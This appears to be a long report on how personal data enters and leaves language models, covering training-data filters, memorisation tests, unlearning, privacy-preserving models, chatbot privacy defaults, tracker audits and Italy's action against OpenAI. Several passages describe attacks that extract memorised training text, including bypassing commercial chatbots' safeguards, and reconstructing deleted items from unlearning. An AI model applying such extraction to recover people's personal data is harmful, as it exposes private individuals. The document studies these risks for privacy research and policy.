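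Companies that train language models usually combine several filters. The simplest excludes whole websites. OpenAI leaves out sites that mainly aggregate personal or sensitive information, according to its *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025). This removes people-search services but not ordinary websites where people mention themselves. In the CommonPool audit, 134 of the 168 résumés came from three image and document hosts, which a developer would have little reason to classify as personal data sites.

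Pattern matching finds data with a regular form. An email address has an @ sign between two strings of characters, and an international bank account number (IBAN) starts with a country code. Software can check trillions of words for such patterns with little computing power. But pattern matching misses personal details in ordinary prose, and it also deletes harmless text. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, did not apply their patterns to mathematics and computer code because these contain too many harmless strings that look like personal data.

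Trained detectors use context to distinguish a person named Rose from the flower. In April 2026, OpenAI published a detector that anyone can run on their own text, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). It recognises eight categories, including names, addresses and passwords. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text* reports that it struggles with languages other than English and does not guarantee legally compliant anonymisation. Developers may also want to keep some names. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that models may learn from personal information to recognise public figures and to understand how names and addresses work in language.

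Deduplication reduces memorisation by removing repeated text, which models are more likely to memorise. But it leaves one copy in place and can miss copies with small differences.

Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that filtering out some personal data can make a model memorise more of what is left. A developer therefore cannot judge a filter only by counting what it deleted.

### What leading developers say they remove

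Developers' public reports contain little of this detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, covers more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. It names Common Crawl as a source and says that OpenAI uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information". The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the safety report for an earlier model.

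| Developer | What it says about personal data | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Filters reduce it | No categories, methods or figures |
| Google, Gemma 2 and VaultGemma | Filters remove "certain personal information or other sensitive data" | No list of what "certain" covers |
| Anthropic, as PYMNTS describes its California disclosure | May be present incidentally in web data; not used to identify or target people | A general statement |
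| Apertus | Email addresses, IP addresses and IBANs replaced with markers | Exact categories, with the code published |

Nobody outside OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could tell from these statements whether the forum post about multiple sclerosis was in the training data. An outsider can check the Apertus team's statement, although it seems much less reassuring at first because it covers only three kinds of data.

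A California law on training data that took effect in January 2026 fairly clearly changed what companies publish. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Goodwin, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic posted new disclosures in response. PYMNTS, a trade publication, notes that the law permits estimates and general descriptions, which encourages companies to disclose as little as they can. The EU form has separate fields for copyright opt-outs and illegal content but none for personal data, and OpenAI put its sentence about filtering in a general description and a comment box.

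### Testing a model for memorised text

A model may reveal some of its training data even when the dataset is secret. The standard test for this, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), uses 100 consecutive tokens from the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

Google ran this test on its Gemma models with about a million samples of their training text, and also counted near-copies, in which up to 10% of the continuation differed. Every version trained in the ordinary way had memorised a detectable amount of this text, though newer versions had memorised less. Google's researchers attribute the improvement to changes in model design and training, and do not mention privacy law.

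*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that language models memorise from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. The range is wide because researchers tested different models and datasets in different ways. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises research showing that memorisation increases with model size and with repetition of the text. The paper also describes researchers who bypassed the safeguards of commercial chatbots and extracted training text on a large scale.

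A low score on the test offers only limited reassurance. A model may have memorised a passage that the tester's prompt doesn't lead it to reproduce, so the results are a minimum estimate of how much it has memorised. The test also detects long verbatim copies, whereas a privacy breach can be much shorter. If a chatbot were asked about the woman from the forum and named her illness, it would disclose health data without repeating any of her sentences.

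Outsiders also need to know some of the training text before they can run the test. They can find it for Apertus, because anyone can inspect its training data. They have to guess what text GPT-6 Astra was trained on, and guessing works better for famous books than for a private person's post.

### The case that the risk is overstated

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that European regulators treat releasing a model almost like releasing its training data. But an attacker has to infer the data from the model, which Domingo-Ferrer thinks is much harder than the research literature suggests.

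The argument begins with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose Alice finds that a record matching her neighbour Neil's age, job and postcode was in the training data. Unless the dataset covers the whole population, the record could belong to somebody else with the same details, and Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the dataset covers everyone, Alice learns nothing from finding Neil in it. She could still learn his income, but only if everyone who matched his details earned about the same.

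Experiments support some of this scepticism. Domingo-Ferrer cites a study in which membership attacks on the original training data of large language models did barely better than random guessing. Attacks on fine-tuning data were far more successful.

Reconstructing whole records is even harder if the attacker has to try every possibility. A record with 64 bits of information has 2^64 possible values, about 18 billion billion, too many to test one by one. Other methods need access to the calculations made during training, which outsiders normally don't have. Even an attacker who produces a plausible record may be unable to tell whether it is real.

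These points are persuasive for tables of anonymous records but less so for chatbots. When an attacker prompts a model with the start of a memorised passage, the model produces the rest, so the attacker doesn't have to search 2^64 possibilities. Domingo-Ferrer calls such prompting a guessing exercise, yet it has recovered real training text from commercial systems. The deniability argument also depends on records that several people could share, and a post with a full name and a diagnosis is much harder to deny.

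Researchers also disagree about how to test defences. Some plant random strings in the training data and check whether the model repeats them. Domingo-Ferrer objects that random strings are unusually easy to detect, so the test exaggerates the danger. That criticism is fair when estimating the risk to ordinary prose, but the test seems about right for identity numbers, which are close to random strings.

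Domingo-Ferrer advises developers to avoid defences that badly damage a model when the threat is small. Regulators could accept this and still be strict about fine-tuning on small, sensitive datasets. Domingo-Ferrer acknowledges that if every record in a dataset comes from a patient with the same disease, learning that someone is in the dataset reveals their diagnosis.

### Erasing one person from a trained model

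Training adjusts each weight in a model using a vast number of documents, and a single post may have slightly changed many weights. Hong and colleagues call deletion after training a deeply unresolved technical and legal problem.

Retraining the model from scratch without the post is the surest method because it removes the post's influence completely, provided that the company has found every copy. But it is extremely expensive. Google used 2,048 specialised chips to train VaultGemma, a small model by current standards, and no company could repeat a full training run for each request. Developers do train new models regularly, however. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra as a new model rather than modifying an earlier one, so it had the opportunity to leave out data that people had objected to, but it doesn't disclose in its summary whether it did so.

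Machine unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining by adjusting the finished model. It is difficult to prove that unlearning has worked, because a failed attempt to extract the deleted text may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. Unlearning can also create a new risk. Domingo-Ferrer describes an experiment in which researchers compared a simple model before and after unlearning and used the difference to reconstruct the deleted item. They could confirm that the reconstruction was correct only because they already had the original, which a real attacker would not have.

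Output filters block certain answers without changing the model. A company can add one within hours, but the information may still be in the weights, and a filter on a person's name can also affect other people with the same name. Filters are of little use once a developer has published the weights, since anyone can then run the model without the filters.

There is little public evidence on which of these methods companies use when someone requests erasure. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* offers "removal of certain personal information from ChatGPT responses", but does not promise to remove the information from the model. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions neither unlearning nor retraining in response to a request. If companies usually respond by filtering outputs, people who request erasure gain useful protection against being named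 in a chat, but their data may remain in the model.

### Apertus: a model designed to comply

Two recent models show what developers can do when privacy is one of their stated aims. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the first, Apertus, in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes three measures relevant to personal data.

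The first concerns crawling permissions. Developers who respect robots.txt files usually apply the permissions in force on the day of the crawl. The Apertus team instead looked up the January 2025 permissions for the largest websites in its data, up to two million of them. If a site refused AI crawlers at that date, the team removed its pages, including those collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. The woman's entire post, including the medical details, would have been removed if the forum's owner had opted out by then, but she could not have opted out herself.

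The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and IBANs with markers.

The last measure the team used, Goldfish loss, changes how the model is trained. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a passage. With Goldfish loss, it skips a small share of them, so it never learns the complete passage. A formula based on the 50 preceding tokens determines which ones to skip, so identical copies have the same gaps. To test the method, the team planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each. The models reproduced them no better than passages they had never seen.

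The model closely reproduced only 22 of the 10,672 planted passages, all from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. Copies of these works on the web had different line breaks, which changed where the gaps fell, so the model could learn from one copy what was missing in another. A model could reproduce personal details in the same way if several websites republish them in different layouts.

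Short personal details may escape even without copies. The team skipped about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or 2%. If the gaps fall more or less at random, the chance that a telephone number of ten tokens contains none is:

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

The method would therefore not protect four out of five such numbers. It suits long passages from books, which the team used to test it.

Nobody has isolated the effect of these measures on performance. On a set of held-out tests, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 51.4%, compared with 58.3% for OLMo 2, a fully open model less than half its size, and 65.8% for Meta's Llama 3.3. On tests of cultural knowledge, it scored higher than OLMo 2, 61.5% to 58.1%. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute these gaps to the privacy measures. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) provides better evidence because it compared models trained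 with and without the data that robots.txt opt-outs exclude. It found no significant loss in performance from excluding the data, but it tested only models of a size that a university could afford to train, and the loss could grow as more sites opt out.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they chose the filters to comply with the data provisions of the EU's AI Act and similar regulations, and they refer to a legal assessment under Swiss law. This is good evidence that rules can lead to technical change, at least in a public project that set out to comply. It is weaker evidence about privacy law in particular, because the opt-outs and Goldfish loss also protect copyright, and only the three patterns are aimed specifically at personal data.

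### VaultGemma and the price of a guarantee

The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google trained a model of the same name, with 1 billion weights, using differential privacy from the first step. Training adjusts a model's weights after each batch of text. Google limited how much any one sequence of 1,024 tokens could contribute to an adjustment, then added random noise. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences, so the noise hides the contribution of any single sequence while the model can still learn patterns that many sequences share.

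The result is a mathematical guarantee. For any outcome, such as the model's reproducing a certain telephone number:

probability with the sequence ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2 and δ (delta) is about one in ten billion. Since e^2 ≈ 7.4, including a sequence in the training data can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, plus δ, which is negligible. If the model had almost no chance of producing the number without the sequence, training on the sequence leaves that chance very small. In Google's memorisation test, VaultGemma was the only Gemma model with no detectable copying.

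The guarantee applies to sequences, not people, and the difference matters a great deal in law. Someone who appears on many web pages is in many sequences. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Under the standard rule for groups, the factor for seven copies rises from e^2 to e^14, or about 1.2 million. The model may well protect someone whose data is repeated this way in practice, but the mathematical guarantee for them is weak.

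The cost in performance is large:

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap with Gemma 3 comes from that model's newer design and different training, but Google's own researchers still estimate that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training.

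Differential privacy also makes models less factually accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) checked each factual claim in encyclopedia articles written by models. VaultGemma made more false claims than comparable Gemma models. The researchers also fine-tuned an older model on articles about recent AI products. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The last figure is slightly below the 32.9% the model scored before fine-tuning.

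Private models protect people by missing rare facts, but Ramesh and colleagues found that the models replaced those facts with invented ones. A model that never learned about the woman's multiple sclerosis might attribute a different disease to her. That would protect her secret but create another problem under the GDPR, which also requires personal data to be accurate.

These drawbacks match the complaints that Klymenko and colleagues heard from developers. Google said it released VaultGemma to speed up research on private AI, and its report cites no privacy law. Differential privacy could help a developer argue that a model is anonymous, but the model must meet the EDPB's test for every person in the training data, and a guarantee for each sequence of 1,024 tokens doesn't show that it does.

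## Audits of privacy policies, default settings and replies to personal data requests

Outsiders who can't inspect a company's training data can still read its privacy policy, open an account to see which settings are on by default, ask for their own data, and record what their browser transmits while they chat. These checks mostly concern what users type into chatbots, so they reveal little about scraped text such as the forum post. But they let outsiders see whether a company treats users in two countries differently, which is rarely possible with training data.

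### What six developers told their users

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied the privacy documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to documents about the chatbot. Then they opened accounts and collected the documents linked from the sign-up pages, chat windows and settings. They found 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. They coded these by hand, using categories from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and the GDPR along with new ones for AI training, and a second researcher checked each coder's work.

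Researchers who studied six AI developers concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in Amazon's chat window, which warned that the company might keep and review conversations to improve its services, including AI models. Their comparison table lists Amazon's default as "not specified". Anthropic had trained only on the chats of users who opted in, but it announced a change in August 2025, shortly before the study came out.

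The companies differed more in how they treated children. Anthropic accepted no users under 18 but did not verify users' ages. Microsoft accepted teenagers but excluded their chats from training, and Google used teenagers' chats only if they opted in. King and colleagues infer that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably trained on teenagers' chats by default, because these companies accepted users from the age of 13 and described no separate treatment for them. The companies did not state this themselves, and for Amazon the inference conflicts with the study's own table, which records that the company did not accept teenagers.

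Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and telephone numbers from chats before training. Other developers may do the same without mentioning it in their policies.

### Defaults in 2026

The companies have since revised many of these terms. The table draws on four company pages: OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Microsoft's Copilot FAQ. For Google's default, the table uses an earlier version of the notice, in which Google (2025) stated that the activity setting was on for adults and off for under-18s unless they turned it on.

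| | Trains on consumer chats by default? | How to stop it | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats for up to 30 days |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, for adults | Turn off "Keep activity" or use temporary chats | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years if a person has reviewed the chat |
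| Anthropic (Claude) | Users must choose a setting | Turn off model improvement or use incognito chats | Up to five years in training systems if the user allows training; deleted chats leave storage within 30 days |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes, except for under-18s and in six countries | Turn off model training | 18 months |

Anthropic presents training on users' data as something they allow. It showed existing users a pop-up and gave them until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to make a choice before they could continue using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). King and colleagues still classify this as training by default. Christakis, a law professor who compared five chatbots' policies and interfaces, does the same in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, a summary of that comparison.

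Each opt-out has limits or drawbacks. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Christakis found that at least two of the five companies let a single click override the opt-out this way without warning the user. Google ties training to chat history, so a user who opts out by turning off "Keep activity" can no longer return to old conversations. Turning off Anthropic's setting does not affect models the company has already trained or training runs in progress.

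Several companies' terms now allow more training on user data than before. King and colleagues recorded in May 2025 that Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training. Microsoft now includes images and files after removing identifying details. According to Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024), Microsoft's opt-out originally covered past, present and future data. In its current FAQ, Microsoft promises to exclude only future conversations, although the wording may have changed without a change in practice. The GDPR stayed the same throughout, so it evidently did not prevent these changes.

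The legitimate interests test considers users' reasonable expectations, so what it allows depends partly on what users expect. Christakis cites a UK study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, and a US survey in which 45% of adults thought chatbot companies should never store health information. Neither result measures whether people expect their data to be used for training, but both make it harder to argue that a default buried in the settings matches users' expectations.

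### The same company in different countries

Microsoft provides the clearest regional comparison. When it announced that it would train on consumer data, it promised in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* not to use data from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) "until further notice". By August 2026, its FAQ listed six countries where it did not train on users' data: Brazil, China (excluding Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. Neither the European Economic Area nor the UK was on the list. On these terms, Copilot users in France now have the same default as users in the United States.

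Europeans' chats stayed out of Microsoft's training data for a time, which is a technical difference and not just a new notice. Microsoft writes that it expands training gradually to comply with local privacy laws, so the law was at least part of its reason. But Microsoft now trains on chats in Europe and not in Brazil, which modelled its privacy law on the GDPR. That pattern is hard to explain by the strictness of the legal text alone. Enforcement, lawsuits or business priorities could account for it.

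Google also seems to have given European users personalisation based on Gemini chat history later than others. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Google excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK until April 2026, when it extended the feature worldwide. An automated summary of a policy change is fairly weak evidence, but Google's current notice does treat the related Memory feature differently under European law, relying on the user's consent.

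In the EU and the UK, Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on chats. Users there can object to the processing or ask Google to correct inaccurate data about them in Gemini's answers, using a help page or a menu below the answer. The retention periods in the notice are the same for everyone. Europeans therefore start with the same default as Americans but have an additional legal route. How useful it is depends on how often Google accepts objections. Meta similarly gives Europeans a form for objecting, while King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out in the policies that apply to its US users.

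The CCPA gives Californians rights over data that companies already hold, but it does not require them to ask permission before training on chats. Its influence is easier to see in the companies' wording. All five providers in Christakis's comparison promise not to sell users' data, usually in the terms of US state laws, but the promise still allows them to share chats with contractors who run their servers or review conversations.

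OpenAI and Anthropic describe their settings for training on users' data without distinguishing between regions. This could mean that the GDPR had no effect on these settings, or that it changed them for users everywhere. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), OpenAI added its opt-out in April 2023, after Italy had banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. When a company responds to pressure from one country by adding a safeguard worldwide, comparing regions cannot reveal the effect of that pressure.

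Within any one country, there is a larger gap between how companies treat consumers' data and business customers' data. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) that it does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Microsoft likewise does not train on data from people who sign in with a work account. The GDPR may contribute, because it allows a company that handles data for a customer to use it only as that customer instructs. But American businesses get this default too, which suggests that customers' bargaining power matters at least as much.

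### Asking for access, correction or erasure

Under the GDPR, a company must normally answer an erasure request within one month, though it can extend the deadline by two months (*What Should LLMs Forget?*, 2025). These deadlines would make it simple to design a study of response rates and delays, but response times could be misleading because some data is much easier to retrieve than other data.

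Developers can answer requests about chats more easily than requests about training data. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users request a copy of their data from the settings menu, and Anthropic removes a deleted conversation from its storage within 30 days. If testers asked only about their own accounts, both companies would probably do well. The woman who posted about her multiple sclerosis may have no account, so an export tool would give her nothing. To answer her properly, a developer would have to search its training data for her name and copies of her post.

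The developer would also have to decide what to tell the woman about the model. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a developer could question the model about her or let her propose the questions. The developer would then have to warn her that the results are approximate, because nobody can extract everything a model has memorised and the model may generate false answers. A developer could instead reply that the model contains no personal data, citing the data protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark, which have taken the view that language models do not store personal data in their weights. Another developer could give her the opposite answer and cite the EDPB, which wants authorities to decide case by case.

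Erasure requests raise the same problem, and removing one person's data from a trained model is also technically difficult. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes how Alexander Hanff asked OpenAI to delete its GPT models entirely, arguing that blocking certain prompts and answers was not erasure. According to the paper, a filter on Hanff's name would not be enough, because a developer cannot check every prompt that might lead to the same information. But deleting a model to satisfy one request would be drastic when millions of people use it, and the EDPB expects authorities to order deletion only where it is proportionate.

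Many people use erasure rights when there is something specific to remove. Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove links from its search results, and 84% come from private individuals, according to *What Should LLMs Forget?* Each result has a web address, so Google can remove it and the person can check that it is gone. Checking a chatbot is harder because it may give a different answer each time, so one test after a request shows little about whether the company complied.

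Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, offer a model for measuring compliance on a larger scale. California requires them to publish how many privacy requests they receive. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) checked the websites of all 522 registered brokers before and after a July 2025 deadline for a privacy policy and the required figures. Comparable figures from chatbot makers would need to separate requests about chats from requests about training data. Otherwise, a company could answer every user who wanted a chat history, refuse everyone who asked about scraped text, and still report a high response rate.

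### California's training data disclosures

AB 2013, the California law on training data that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to disclose whether their datasets contain personal information. Anthropic answered that web data may incidentally include such information, which almost any developer that scrapes the web could truthfully say. This was also largely known already. King and colleagues report that OpenAI and Meta had acknowledged in their 2025 policies that web data may include personal information, and elsewhere in the study they count five out of six developers as having done so.

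In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a description of a dataset from access to it. AB 2013 requires only a description, which can be true but of little use. Someone who reads that a dataset contains personal information still doesn't know whether it contains her post. To find out, she would need what the paper calls membership access, a service that would tell her whether a post she submitted is in the dataset. Offering this would be costly, and a developer would have to decide whether a shortened or reworded copy counts as a match.

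Shen and colleagues also see problems with enforcement and impact. Outsiders can't check a developer's description of its training data by prompting the model, because the model may have been trained on a text that it never reproduces. Publishing a description also may not change how the developer collects or filters data. Shen and colleagues draw on research about food labels and other compulsory disclosures. Their argument about personal information is convincing, because a developer can satisfy the requirement with one sentence and leave the dataset unchanged.

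Voluntary disclosure varies far more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models and business practices. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the index team prepared six more. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and Writer and AI21 Labs also did well. The total score is a poor guide to what a company discloses about personal information because it covers much more than data. But the wide range suggests that the legal minimum explains little of the difference between companies. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more documentation than consumers do.

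### Comparing policies with network traffic

A privacy policy is good evidence of what a company has told its users and what it has reserved the right to do. It can also have legal force, since the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their published promises. It is much weaker evidence of what the company does with personal data. A company whose policy says it "may" use chats for training could be using all of them or none. Anyone who opens an account can confirm that an opt-out switch exists, but outsiders can't see whether the switch keeps a conversation out of a training run.

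Researchers can see what a web page sends to other companies. Many websites contain trackers, small programs from companies such as Google and Meta that report which pages a visitor opens. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened accounts on 20 popular chatbots and typed "pregnancy test near me" into each. They then searched the network traffic for the prompt, the conversation's web address and the test user's identity.

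Seventeen of the chatbots sent information to at least one outside company. In most cases it included the conversation's web address or an identifier, neither of which reveals any text by itself. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable parts of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors saw. All three privacy policies named some recipients of data but left out Clarity. Eight of the 20 policies described recipients only in general terms. In the private modes that some chatbots offer, the researchers saw no conversation text or user identity reach an outside company.

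Jazlan and colleagues also cite earlier audits of add-ons that other developers built for ChatGPT. Only 5.8% of the add-ons' data connections had a privacy policy that disclosed what they collected.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, including 17 designed for education, health or legal advice. The study used a modified browser that recorded which program read which part of the page. Twenty-one chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' exact prompts. One health chatbot passed on a message about anxiety and trouble sleeping. The legal assistant AI Lawyer sent Meta and ByteDance the conversation title and the user's email address in the same request.

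Much of this seems accidental. Trackers routinely collect a page's title, which on a shopping site might be "Men's Running Shoes". On a chatbot's page, the title is often a summary of what the user asked, so the tracker collects that summary. Several companies stated in their policies that they did not sell or share data for targeted advertising, while advertising trackers on their pages were collecting conversation titles or text. Bekos and colleagues suggest that these companies had not fully considered what the trackers would pick up, which would mean the policies were wrong because nobody had compared them with the code.

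Large developers had similar problems. OpenAI states in its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* that it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. Bekos and colleagues recorded ChatGPT sending conversation titles to Meta through a tracker that OpenAI later removed. A title contains less than the full conversation, but it can reveal, for example, that someone asked about multiple sclerosis.

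Bekos and colleagues ran their tests from the United States and accepted every cookie request, so they could not measure the effect of European consent rules. LeakyLM, a 2026 report by researchers at IMDEA Networks in Madrid, provides some evidence by comparing what four chatbots sent when users accepted and rejected non-essential cookies. On Claude, refusal stopped Meta's tracker and the forwarding of data to advertising platforms, but the customer-support tool still received the user's email address and the conversation's web address. On Grok, refusal stopped the Meta and TikTok trackers but not Google Analytics. ChatGPT sent conversation titles to Google Analytics for logged-in users of the free version whether they accepted or rejected the cookies. The researchers have no evidence that any recipient read users' conversations.

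Some companies acted quickly once the problem became public or someone reported it. ChatGPT and Grok dropped the trackers that collected conversation titles, and TheLawGPT changed a tracker's settings after Bekos and colleagues notified it. Perplexity stopped using Meta's tracker three days after users filed a class action in the United States. The German website owners who received letters about Google Analytics had responded similarly. In both cases, outsiders could prove the problem from a browser, and the companies could fix it without losing any training data.

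## What AI companies changed after bans, fines and court cases

Regulators and courts can make a company choose between changing its product and losing a market. When a company's changes quickly follow an order and match it point by point, the order very probably caused them. But regulators choose their targets, so these companies may not be typical. Much of what the public knows about the changes also comes from the companies' own letters.

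### ChatGPT's month offline in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. Press reports of the bug led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to examine the whole service. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users and offering to cooperate.

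The bug played a small part in the order. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about real people. On 11 April the regulator set nine conditions for lifting the ban. Its press release, *ChatGPT* (Garante Privacy, 2023), gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet most of them. OpenAI reported back on 28 April, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day.

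The best record of what OpenAI did is Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine. It summarises the letters between OpenAI and the regulator.

| The Garante's condition | OpenAI's response | Level of change |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice about training, for users and non-users | Added one to its privacy policy and help centre | Documentary |
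| Show the notice before people sign up | Put links on the home, login and sign-up pages | Documentary |
| Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | Chose legitimate interests | Documentary |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | Arranged a newspaper interview and paid notices | Documentary |
| Let non-users object to training | Added an online form for Europeans | Procedural |
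| Let users object to training on their chats | Offered an opt-out form | Procedural |
| Correct false statements about people, or erase their data if correction is impossible | Took requests by email or form and kept researching correction | Procedural |
| Ask users' ages and turn away minors | Asked for a date of birth, refused under-13s and had older teenagers confirm a parent's consent | Technical |
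| Verify ages by 30 September 2023 | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company | Technical |

Both technical changes concern who may use ChatGPT. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to remove anything from its training data or retrain a model, and the models it had already trained stayed as they were. The woman who posted about her multiple sclerosis could now use a form if she saw OpenAI's notice, but she probably never would see it.

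### Changes that had begun before the ban

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary on the case, credits the ban and the related investigations with OpenAI's new notice, opt-out, age checks and European presence, and argues that OpenAI would have done none of this voluntarily. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI wrote in its defence to the Garante that users had been able to object to training through customer support since ChatGPT's launch and through an online form since February 2023. So the opt-out that *Large Language Models as Search Engines* dates to April 2023 had a predecessor, though users would have struggled to find it.

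OpenAI had also started its legal paperwork before the ban, but after it had trained the model and released it to the public. OpenAI and its outside lawyers began documenting the company's legitimate interests on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft of the impact assessment on 24 February. On 14 March, the company added a mention of legitimate interests to its privacy policy. The Garante considered this too late, because the law requires a company to settle its legal basis before it starts processing personal data.

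The effect of the ban itself is clearest in the measures that were new. OpenAI had told non-users nothing about training, and its policy was available only in English. Within 17 days of the April order, it had published a notice covering non-users and a form they could use. No ordinary business reason explains doing this so suddenly for people who were not its customers.

It is much harder to credit the ban with changes to the training data. OpenAI told the Garante that it left out websites with large amounts of personal data, collected nothing from the dark web and used a Microsoft tool to remove personal details from material for fine-tuning. It also said that before training on chats, it separated them from users' accounts, filtered out identifiers and had people check the result. But OpenAI presented the measures for chats as safeguards it already had, and the summary of its May 2023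 letter gives no start date for the web filters. Part of the description is also blacked out in the published decision.

OpenAI wrote that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, and acknowledged that it could not exclude personal information in advance. If it could not correct a false statement about someone, it kept the information out of ChatGPT's answers.

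One later change did affect what OpenAI collected. By November 2023 it was running its own crawler, GPTBot, and website owners anywhere could opt out through robots.txt. The Garante had not asked for this opt-out, and publishers' copyright complaints gave OpenAI another reason to offer it.

### How far the Italian changes spread

The Garante could demand tools only for people connecting from Italy. But OpenAI offered the objection form to Europeans generally, and ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that some of the new information also went to people outside Europe. The age verification system applied only in Italy. Users could verify their age by letting Yoti estimate it from a selfie, scanning an identity document or authorising a temporary 30-pence charge on a credit card. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the person had passed.

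Cost is the likely explanation. Showing a notice to another hundred million people costs almost nothing, while each selfie check costs money and drives some users away. If that is right, companies will more readily apply a locally ordered change worldwide when it affects only a text than when it affects the product.

Some of the changes lasted. ChatGPT users everywhere can still turn off training, and OpenAI has kept a separate privacy policy for Europe.

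### The €15 million fine

The Garante went on investigating after ChatGPT returned. It opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and decided the case on 2 November 2024, two years after the launch. The fine had three parts:

- €9 million for failing to show that it had identified a legal basis before training, for poor information to users and non-users, and for the missing age checks;
- €5.68 million for not running the information campaign as ordered;
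- €320,000 for not reporting the data breach to the Garante.

More than a third of the total fine was for how OpenAI handled a publicity campaign. OpenAI had arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica*, bought space in two newspapers and offered to make an educational video with the Garante. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand, and that the campaign was too small to reach the public, whose data OpenAI had probably collected. It ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, the press and the internet.

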